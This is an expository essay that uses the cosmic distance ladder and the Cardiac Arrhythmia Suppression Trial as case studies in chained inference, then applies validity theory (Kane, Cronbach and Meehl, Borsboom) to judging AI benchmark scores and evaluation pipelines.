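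A curved link also makes random errors lopsided. If a star's parallax is 0.5 thousandths of an arcsecond, give or take 0.1, its distance is 2,000 parsecs but could be 2,500 or 1,667, which average 2,083. An astronomer who converts many noisy parallaxes to distances and then averages them will tend to overestimate the distance, however many there are. The propagation formula treats each link as straight over the range of the error, and JCGM gives extra terms for when the curve matters.

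### The cosmic distance ladder

Astronomers have spent more than a century building and checking a chain that measures how fast the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the more distant ones move faster. The Hubble constant, H₀, is the speed of recession per unit of distance, given throughout in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs). The speed is easy to get from redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light. The distance is harder to measure because no single precise method covers the whole range from nearby stars to remote galaxies.

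*Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes how astronomers combine methods with different ranges. They start with anchors, whose distances come from geometry. In the Milky Way, the Gaia satellite measures the parallaxes of individual stars. In the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, astronomers use pairs of stars that eclipse each other. They work out the stars' true size from their orbits and compare it with the apparent size, which gives the distance to about 1%. In the galaxy NGC 4258, clouds of water vapour that emit radio waves orbit a central black hole, and their motion gives the distance to about 1.5%.

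The next link uses Cepheids, bright stars that pulsate regularly. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt and Edward Pickering reported that Cepheids that pulsate more slowly are brighter. Astronomers use the anchors to learn the true brightness of a Cepheid with a given period. They then measure the periods of Cepheids in more distant galaxies, infer their true brightness, and compare it with how bright they look from Earth to work out how far away they are. This assumes that Cepheids with the same period and chemical composition have the same true brightness everywhere.

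Cepheids are too faint to see in remote galaxies, so astronomers look for them in nearer galaxies where they have also observed a type Ia supernova. This is the explosion of a small, dense star, and its peak brightness is nearly always the same after corrections for colour and duration. Astronomers use the Cepheids to find the galaxy's distance, and from that they calculate the supernova's true brightness. They then use that brightness to work out the distances of supernovae much further away, and compare those distances with the supernovae's redshifts to find how fast the universe is expanding. In 2022 a team called SH0ES calibrated 42 supernovae in 37 galaxies, applied the result to 277 more distant ones, and obtained an expansion rate of 73.04 ± 1.04 kilometres per second per megaparsec.

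Errors in this chain mostly arise as errors of brightness, which astronomers measure in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which fainter objects have higher numbers. If m is an object's apparent magnitude, M its true (absolute) magnitude, and D its distance in megaparsecs, then

m − M = 5 log₁₀ D + 25

An error of 0.05 magnitudes on the left changes D by a factor of 10^(0.05/5) = 1.023, or about 2.3%. If the anchors make everything seem 2.3% too near, H₀ comes out 2.3% too high, or about 1.7 units, because it is a speed divided by a distance.

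### Which errors are shared

Even after correction, the brightness of a single supernova is uncertain by about 0.13 magnitudes, which makes its distance uncertain by about 6%. This error is largely independent from one supernova to the next, so averaging reduces it. Chen and Wang calculate that it falls to about 0.008 magnitudes across the 277 distant supernovae. Across the 42 nearby ones it falls only to 0.02, so the nearby ones limit the precision more, and astronomers would gain little by adding additional distant ones.

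An error in an anchor affects every distance that depends on that anchor, and observing more supernovae does not reduce it. This is why astronomers use three anchors that rely on unrelated geometry. Each has its own problems. For example, Gaia's parallaxes contain a small offset, and the uncertainty left after correcting for it is about 0.9% in distance for the Cepheids that SH0ES used.

The SH0ES team also arranges for some shared errors to cancel. Where possible, it observes near and far Cepheids with the same camera, so if the camera makes everything look slightly too bright, the comparison between them does not change. Shared errors also mostly cancel for supernovae if similar telescope surveys supplied both the nearby and the distant ones. Realistic calibration errors then shift H₀ by only about 0.06, compared with a possible error of about 0.8 if a single survey supplied all the distant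 ones.

Some errors grow with distance and so do not cancel. In distant galaxies, a Cepheid's light can blend with that of its neighbours. The Cepheid then looks brighter and therefore nearer, which makes the estimate of H₀ too high. SH0ES had corrected for this by adding artificial stars to images from the Hubble Space Telescope and checking how bright they appeared. The James Webb Space Telescope allowed a much better test because its near-infrared images are about three times as sharp. Riess and colleagues compared more than 1,000 Cepheids that both telescopes had observed, and the distances differed on average by −0.01 ± 0.03 magnitudes. A large error from crowding would have produced a clearly larger difference.

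### From a ladder to a network

Astronomers now have alternatives for most links. For example, the brightest red giant stars in a galaxy all have about the same brightness, so they can replace Cepheids. Fluctuations in the light of a galaxy whose stars are too close together to separate can replace supernovae. But many of these routes share anchors or supernovae, so they are not independent. Suppose four routes each have an uncertainty of 3%, which includes a 2% uncertainty from a shared anchor. Averaging them gives an uncertainty of 2.3%, not the 1.5% expected if they were independent.

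For this reason, *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) treats all the routes as one system of equations. It enters each shared uncertainty as a covariance, so that the uncertainty counts in every measurement it affects, and solves for all the distances and H₀ together.

The project began with a workshop in Bern in March 2025, which about 40 specialists attended in person, including members of competing teams. Before anyone calculated a value of H₀, the participants held a binding, anonymous vote on which methods to include in the main analysis. A method needed more than half of all votes, counting abstentions. Cepheids received 28 of 29 votes and type Ia supernovae all 32. One method based on another type of supernova narrowly missed, with 15 of 32. The participants also decided in advance which variations to try. Voting first made it difficult to steer the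 analysis towards an expected answer, even unintentionally, by choosing methods after seeing the results.

The result was 73.50 ± 0.81, an uncertainty of 1.1%. Casertano and colleagues then left out one element at a time:

| Left out | H₀ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Cepheids | 72.51 ± 1.30 |
| Red giants, and the galaxy fluctuations they calibrate | 73.53 ± 0.88 |
| The anchor NGC 4258 | 73.08 ± 0.92 |
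| Type Ia supernovae | 73.43 ± 1.80 |
| All Hubble telescope data | 73.75 ± 1.33 |
| All Webb telescope data | 73.00 ± 0.86 |

Dropping the Cepheids lowers the value most, but it also removes 20 supernovae for which Cepheids provide the only distances. When the group removed only those supernovae, the value fell to 72.87, so dropping the remaining Cepheids lowers it by less than 0.4 more.

The analyses in the table share most of their data, so they would agree closely even if the shared data were wrong. Casertano and colleagues point this out and also construct two routes with no data in common. One uses the Milky Way, the Magellanic Clouds, Cepheids and type Ia supernovae, and gives 73.11 ± 0.92. The other uses NGC 4258, red giants, galaxy fluctuations and more distant water-vapour clouds, and gives 73.45 ± 1.78. The agreement between these two routes is much better evidence than the agreement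 in the table, although the second route is only about half as precise as the first.

Adding another method to the network also showed that the method's stated errors were too small. The method infers a spiral galaxy's brightness from how fast it rotates. Its measurements scattered far more than the stated errors allowed, and the group recommended leaving it out until someone re-estimates those errors.

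### The Hubble tension

Cosmologists can also infer H₀ from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. They measure its pattern and use the standard cosmological model to calculate how fast the universe should be expanding today. Combined data from three instruments give 67.24 ± 0.35. The ladder's value is about 9% higher, a disagreement known as the Hubble tension.

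Physicists express such a gap in units of σ, the combined standard uncertainty of the two values. Casertano and colleagues put the gap at 7.1σ. Chen and Wang combine seven routes and get 73.30 ± 0.92, which is 5.6σ from the value obtained with the Planck satellite alone. Random errors of the stated size would produce a gap of more than 5σ less than one time in a million.

The gap alone does not show whether the error is in the ladder or in the microwave-background value, which also comes from a chain. One link in that second chain is a theory that covers more than 13 billion years of expansion. If both sets of measurements are sound, the fault is in that theory.

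The ladder's internal checks limit where an error could be. A 9% error in distance corresponds to about 0.19 magnitudes. In the network, Cepheid distances based on the three anchors differ from the overall solution by 0.02 magnitudes or less, so no single anchor can be wrong by close to 0.19 magnitudes. Casertano and colleagues conclude that no error in a single method or dataset could remove the tension, and their tests support this.

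They go further and say that their results discredit the idea that "unknown unknowns" could have misled astronomers. But even their two separate routes assume that stars and galaxies of a given type are alike near and far. Chen and Wang report that other researchers got lower values by changing how they treated one link. Wojtak and Hjorth assumed a consistent model of how dust dims nearby and distant supernovae, and their value fell from 73.4 to 70.5, which would halve the gap. Chen and Wang describe this proposal as still debated. Dhawan and colleagues calibrated the same 67 distant supernovae in two ways. Cepheids gave 74.8 and red giants gave 70.9, though the red giant calibration relied on only 18 supernovae. The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

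A measurement that does not use the ladder would help. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026) used quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. If another galaxy lies in front of a quasar, its gravity bends the quasar's light into several images. The light in each image takes a different path, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delay and a model of the nearer galaxy's mass give a distance in one step.

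From 11 quasars, the team obtained 71.1, with an uncertainty of +2.4 and −2.3. Its software hid the central values until the internal review was complete, and the team published the result without changes. The value is about 1σ below the network's and 1.7σ above the microwave background's, so it is compatible with both, and Birrer and colleagues acknowledge that it is not precise enough to settle the question. When they combined it with two other methods that avoid the ladder, the result differed from the microwave background's value by 2.7σ, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the ladder provides.

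This shorter chain also has a weak link, because a uniform sheet of extra mass in front of the quasar would change the inferred H₀ without changing how the images look. In a companion paper, Birrer and colleagues describe how researchers first dealt with this by assuming a particular shape for the galaxy's mass, which gave 74.2 with an uncertainty of 2% from seven quasars. In 2020 the team dropped that assumption and relied on the motions of the galaxy's stars instead. The same seven quasars then gave 74.5 with an uncertainty of 8%, so the earlier precision had come largely from the assumption. Better data on the stars' motions and four more quasars have since brought the uncertainty down to about 3%.

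In the 1970s, rival groups of astronomers obtained values of about 50 and 100 for the Hubble constant. Astronomers had reduced the disagreement to about 10% by 2001, when a project using the Hubble Space Telescope found 72 ± 8. A 9% gap between the measured value and the one predicted by a theory of the universe can now raise doubts about the theory only because the distance ladder has become so precise.

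### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Astronomers observe the quantities in their chain but cannot change them. A chain can fail in another way when people act on a proxy to change the target quantity.

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, and doctors in the 1980s knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, the damage leads to extra beats, and extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Several drugs suppressed extra beats, so it seemed to follow that they would save lives. Extra beats were being used as what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a proxy they measure in a trial in place of the outcome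 that matters to patients.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that inference. Doctors enrolled people who had suffered a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least 6 extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor. In a first phase, each patient tried the drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in about three-quarters of those who had enrolled by the end of March 1989, and only patients with this response went on to the main trial. They were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in everyone being compared.

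The trial's safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989. According to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial, the board was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died. In the placebo group, the figure was 22 of 725. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, covered an average of ten months:

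| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

After one year, 95% of the placebo group and 90% of the drug group were still alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

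The drugs did suppress the extra beats, which was the first link in this chain. The second link was a real correlation, as patients with more extra beats did die more often. Yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a proxy that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

One can see how this is possible by splitting the drug's effect into two parts:

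effect on deaths = effect through extra beats + effect by all other routes

Doctors had reasoned only about the first part, the effect of suppressing the extra beats, and even that may have been close to zero. If damage to the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, the two will be correlated, but suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. The second part, the drugs' effect by other routes, was clearly harmful. The drugs slow the electrical signals in the heart, and the usual explanation is that in scarred muscle this can start a fatal rhythm. The trial measured only the total effect, which was about 5 extra deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the beats had saved 1 patient in 100, the drugs must have killed about 6 in 100 by other routes.

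The paradox can also arise without a second route. Suppose a drug suppresses extra beats in most patients, for whom they are harmless, but increases them in a few, for whom they are deadly. The average number of extra beats falls while deaths rise. The trial's first phase made this explanation less likely by excluding patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the result especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm. A randomized comparison of the two ends of the chain, drug and death, revealed the problem. More accurate counting of heartbeats would not have revealed it. A similar failure can occur when developers train an AI model to do well on a proxy.

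Doctors often cite the trial as proof that statistics are a better guide than reasoning from mechanisms. The philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees, and argues that it mainly shows bias caused by the drug industry's money. Both readings can be true, because people with a financial interest in a proxy have little reason to pay for a test of whether it works.

The investigators continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, and changed the entry rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). That trial also ended early, because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

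The result may not apply beyond patients who have had heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, puts the increase in the risk of death at 2.5 times (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and accepts that it justified the official warning against giving flecainide to patients like those in the trial. But doctors also began to avoid the drug in many other heart conditions, a practice for which the review finds no direct supporting data. They had wrongly assumed that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, and now they added another untested link by assuming that what happened after heart attacks would happen in other heart diseases.

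## Stating the claim and writing out the links from score to ability

The heart-drug trial could show that a link was wrong because doctors had stated it clearly enough to test. They had said that if a drug suppresses extra heartbeats, fewer patients should die. People who compare AI models often don't state the links from score to ability.

Suppose a developer runs two models on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Model A solves 70% and model B solves 64%, so the developer announces that A is more capable. This claim could mean only that A solved more of these 500 tasks. It could also mean that A is better at programming, that A has more general ability, or that a company would get more useful work out of A.

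The claim about useful work needs the whole chain, from the models' answers to their usefulness in work. A narrower claim needs fewer links. A company that only wants its bugs fixed can infer performance on those bugs from programming ability, without considering general ability.

Anyone judging the developer's claim should first rewrite it until it is clear what would make it false. One version is "Given the same tools and time limit, A would fix a larger share of the bugs that users report in open-source Python projects than B would." This version specifies the conditions and the kind of task. It ranks A above B but leaves open how much better A is.

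### Kane's chain of inferences

Educational testers have long had to defend similar claims. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane treats validation as assessing an argument. Someone first writes down every inference and assumption between the test answers and the conclusion, then asks whether the argument is complete and the assumptions are plausible.

Kane distinguishes four kinds of inference, and a driving test involves all of them. In scoring, the examiner turns the learner's driving into a mark. Generalisation is the inference that the learner would have got much the same mark on another day, on another route or with another examiner. Extrapolation is the inference that someone who passes will drive safely in conditions the test left out, such as ice. In the decision, the authorities use the mark to grant or refuse a licence.

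| Kane's inference | Link in the A-versus-B chain | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From answers to score | The scoring rule accepts good code and rejects bad code, equally for both models |
| Generalisation | From these 500 tasks to all tasks of the same kind | The 500 tasks are a fair sample, and neither model met them in training |
| Extrapolation | From such tasks to ability in programming | The tasks require most of what programming requires |
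| Extrapolation | From programming to general ability | Models that program better are usually better at other things |
| Extrapolation | From general ability to usefulness in work | The job rewards the same ability under its own conditions |
| Decision | From usefulness to a choice, such as buying A | The benefits outweigh the price and the harm from mistakes |

Inferring programming ability from a benchmark score takes two steps, from the sampled tasks to all tasks of that kind, and from that kind of task to programming in general. Each step can fail separately. A score on 500 well-chosen bug fixes may generalise to all bug fixes and still be a poor guide to how well a model designs a new program, a problem that adding more bug fixes to the benchmark would not solve.

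*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) warns that machine-learning researchers use the word "generalisation" differently. They apply it mainly to a model, which generalises if it does well on material it has not seen, whereas in Kane's framework it applies to a result, which generalises if it would recur under other test conditions.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's method to machine learning. One of its cases is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to track progress in image recognition. The claim to be tested is that a model that makes fewer errors on ImageNet is better at classifying images in general.

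About 20% of the images have several plausible labels, so the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if the official label was among the model's five guesses. This scoring rule was a weak point, because a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would get full marks. When Recht and colleagues collected new photographs in the same way as the originals, the models' accuracy also fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make a narrower claim, that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model is better at classifying images, but not of how many errors a model will make on other images.

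Their procedure is to state the claim, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the claim. Following Kane, they compare the argument to a bridge, which may be unusable if a single span fails, even if the others are sound. Evaluators should therefore look for the weakest part of the argument first.

### Defining the ability

We need to define programming ability before we can judge whether the 500 tasks require most of what programming requires. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend a framework from political science that separates four levels.

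The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. For "programming ability", this includes designing systems, finding bugs and writing code that others can read. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things people can observe. Here it might be "the ability to fix reported bugs without breaking anything else". The instrument is the set of procedures that apply the definition, such as the tests that check each fix and the rule for adding up the results. The measurements are the scores of 70% and 64%.

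Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. In the paper's main example, evaluators measure how much of a model's output demeans certain social groups. People with disabilities, who are well placed to notice gaps in the definition, might point out that it omits a common pattern, calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a software bug that leaves one type of phrase out of the total, but this takes programming skill.

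Evaluators can also compare the instrument with another that uses the same definition. If the results differ, at least one instrument is faulty. If the other instrument uses a different definition, a difference in results could come from the definitions or the instruments.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, developers use both MATH and FrontierMath as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed to test problem-solving, while FrontierMath grew out of interest in what AI could contribute to mathematical research. One model could score higher on MATH and another on FrontierMath without either benchmark being wrong.

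### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

Some claims don't need a definition of an abstract ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a criterion, which people can measure directly, and a construct, which they cannot. Suppose an AI system reliably solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Someone might claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This claim is about a criterion, and anyone with the textbook can check it. The claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is about a construct, and needs much more evidence.

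In the coding example, "A will fix more of our company's bugs than B" is a claim about a criterion, which the company can test by giving both models a sample of its bugs. If benchmark scores have predicted such results well for many earlier models, the company can also rely on that correlation, which replaces several links with a single measured one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks only because the score predicts something else the employer cares about.

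This shortcut works only in situations similar to those where someone has measured the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl point out that counsellors often have to predict how people will behave in new situations, and that this requires a general idea such as proneness to anxiety. Buyers of AI models are often in the same position because they keep finding new uses for the models.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the distinction to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, so the score is reasonable evidence of how well a system answers questions of that kind. The GPQA paper offers much less evidence that a high score indicates general reasoning ability. It does not compare GPQA scores with scores on other reasoning tests, and it is unclear how much the questions test reasoning rather than memory.

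### Three accounts of construct validity

If a claim is about a construct, someone has to show that the test measures that construct. Psychologists have three main accounts of what this requires.

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of predicted relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This fits the idea that X measures proneness to anxiety, but X might instead measure academic ambition, so the researchers test further predictions. The results favour anxiety, because X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of how tense a person is, but has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which one would expect to be related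 to ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl also use correlations to estimate how much of a test reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in the test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, at least 36% of the variation probably reflects creativity, so the true share would be between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the task might both also measure something else.

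To validate a coding benchmark in this way, evaluators would first predict which other measurements its scores should correlate with. They might expect a strong correlation with expert programmers' ratings of the models' code, and a weaker one with how well the models recall historical facts. They would then test many models to see whether the predictions hold.

Samuel Messick and Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity applies to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. Under this account, the makers of a coding benchmark would have to write out a chain like the one in the table for each intended use and give evidence for every link. If the score is used to make a decision, they would also need evidence about the decision's consequences. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether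 people should use it for a given purpose are different questions, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets out the causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury rise. The paper recommends studying how the attribute affects the score, instead of how it correlates with other attributes. For the coding benchmark, researchers would have to find something inside the models that amounts to programming ability and show that a difference in it produced A's lead. If A was ahead only because it had seen some of the tasks in training, the score would not be a valid measure of programming ability, however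 well it correlated with other scores.

### Whether AI benchmarks need a network

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. The causal account requires evidence that abilities such as reasoning exist inside a model, and researchers who study models' inner workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris. The inferential account is a guide to defending a conclusion about reasoning, but it is little help in working out what reasoning is.

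In Freiesleben's procedure, evaluators choose a network before they write any test items. They then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks in the network, check whether the scores correlate as predicted, and revise the benchmarks or the network if they don't. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top.

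The argument is convincing on one point, which is that "A is better at reasoning than B" has no clear meaning until someone says what else should be true of a better reasoner. But this makes the network part of Kane's method, not a rival to it. Kane accepted that conclusions about constructs usually need a network, as Freiesleben acknowledges, and Freiesleben's earlier paper with Zezulka includes a theory of the construct among the conditions an argument must meet. A claim about a criterion does not need a network.

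Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to find this advice easier to follow, because running the same models on dozens of benchmarks is easier than giving the same people dozens of tests. The scores are easier to collect, but if newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, almost all of their scores will be correlated. Evaluators will then struggle to find low correlations like the ones that ruled out ambition in the anxiety example.

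A network borrowed from human psychology may also be wrong for AI. In people, reasoning and working memory are correlated, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory. This mismatch could arise because one or both benchmarks are faulty, or because the human theory doesn't apply to models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since few have been carefully validated. But nobody has validated the human theory for language models either, so a mismatch alone is not a good reason to conclude that the benchmarks are faulty.

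The causal account has an advantage when people act on a score. Extra heartbeats were correlated with deaths, but suppressing them did not save lives. Similarly, developers train models in ways that raise benchmark scores, and correlations among earlier models do not show whether the training also raises ability. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to find out, taken from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test is a valid measure of how well pupils think if coaching that raises their scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor one if only the scores improve. Evaluators could likewise check whether training that raises a model's coding score also improves the code it writes outside the benchmark, without first settling whether programming ability exists inside the model.

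### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark makers provide evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

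One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and another sorted the answers into categories. The team reviewed 46 of the papers twice to see how closely the results agreed. The average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, the two reviews would match about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people define in many ways. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, goes further and reports that around half of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition, but a contested definition can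 still be clear.

Many of the benchmarks also had a weak generalisation link. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning tasks from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

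Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers can't directly tell whether a gap such as 70% to 64% is more than chance. Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but the reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured what users want better than earlier designs did.

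A benchmark with these weaknesses can still support a narrow claim. Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, is generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems. They are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning.

The review is a weaker guide to the tests developers use for the newest models, because it stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

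### How strong the links must be

How much evidence a link needs depends on how the score will be used. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses. Researchers use a benchmark as a compass to find out whether a change has made a model better. A buyer or regulator uses it as a certificate to show that a system is good enough for a particular purpose.

A benchmark used as a compass only has to rank models in the right order. The ImageNet scores did this, even though the models' accuracy fell on new photographs. But benchmarks do not always rank models reliably. In another of Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases, researchers entered 160 models in a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When the organisers repeatedly drew new test sets from the same data, the model that best predicted school grades changed more than half the time. Koyejo adds that the order can change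 if some developers have trained their models for the test more than others.

A certificate requires a model's score to be meaningful on its own, not only in comparison with other models' scores. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let model A change the hospital's software without a human check. Knowing that A is better than B doesn't help if neither is safe enough. The hospital also can't tell from a benchmark score of 70% how often A would fail on the hospital's software, or how much harm the failures would do.

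A mistake also harms different people in each case. Researchers who misread a compass waste their own time and computing power, while a wrong certificate often harms people who had no part in the test, such as the hospital's patients. A company can reduce the risk by running a trial before committing. Regulators often have to rely on evidence from before release, and developers have an incentive to train their models to do well on whatever test the rules specify. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, a classification that brings additional legal duties.

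They propose requiring stronger evidence for claims that could do more harm if wrong. A claim that a model reasons well enough to decide which patients need urgent care would require independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games could require much less. They also recommend agreeing on the acceptable risk before anyone examines the evidence. Otherwise, a buyer who already prefers A could lower the standard until 70% is enough.

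## From a model's answers to a score

The first link in the A-versus-B chain runs from the models' answers to a score. To report that model A solved 70% of 500 coding tasks, a developer has to choose a prompt, a set of tools, a computer to run the code on, a service that supplies the model, and a rule for marking the answers. Another laboratory could choose differently and get a different score from the same model.

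Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, has described most of these stages and what can go wrong in them.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Effect on the score | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings | The wording misleads the model, or a limit cuts its reply short | Usually lower | Try other prompts and look for replies that stop early |
| Scaffold and tools | The scaffold suits one model badly, or its makers tuned it on the benchmark | Either way | Try a second scaffold, and rerun the first |
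| Execution environment | Programs run out of memory, or the model finds the solution online | Lower or higher, respectively | Count crashes and read the record of web requests |
| Model provider | The service returns errors or ignores a setting | Usually lower | Compare with the developer's own service |
| Answer extraction | The software misses a correct answer in the reply | Usually lower | Look for scores below chance and read the replies |
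| Grading | The answer key is wrong, or the tests are too strict or too lax | Either way | Ask experts to check a sample of failures and passes |
| Averaging | There are few items, or many are alike | Either way, by chance | Calculate the standard error |

Many of Epoch AI's figures come from models released in 2025, and newer measurements change the picture for some stages.

### Prompt and sampling settings

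GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test, is about as simple as a benchmark can be. Yet the four software libraries that Epoch AI compared all word its instructions differently. They also use different defaults, from 0 to 1, for temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words.

When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied about as much.

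Settings seem to have mattered more for older models. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not find out which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

A single bad setting can still ruin a result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark's software stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its replies were cut off before the answer, which would have been obvious to anyone who read them. Letting the model finish, and ignoring its reasoning when looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

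### Scaffold and tools

Many benchmarks now test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The scaffold, the part of the harness that operates the model, determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see, and when it has to stop.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes in open-source Python projects, moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

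Most comparisons of this kind ran each combination only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points for eight of the twelve scaffold comparisons.

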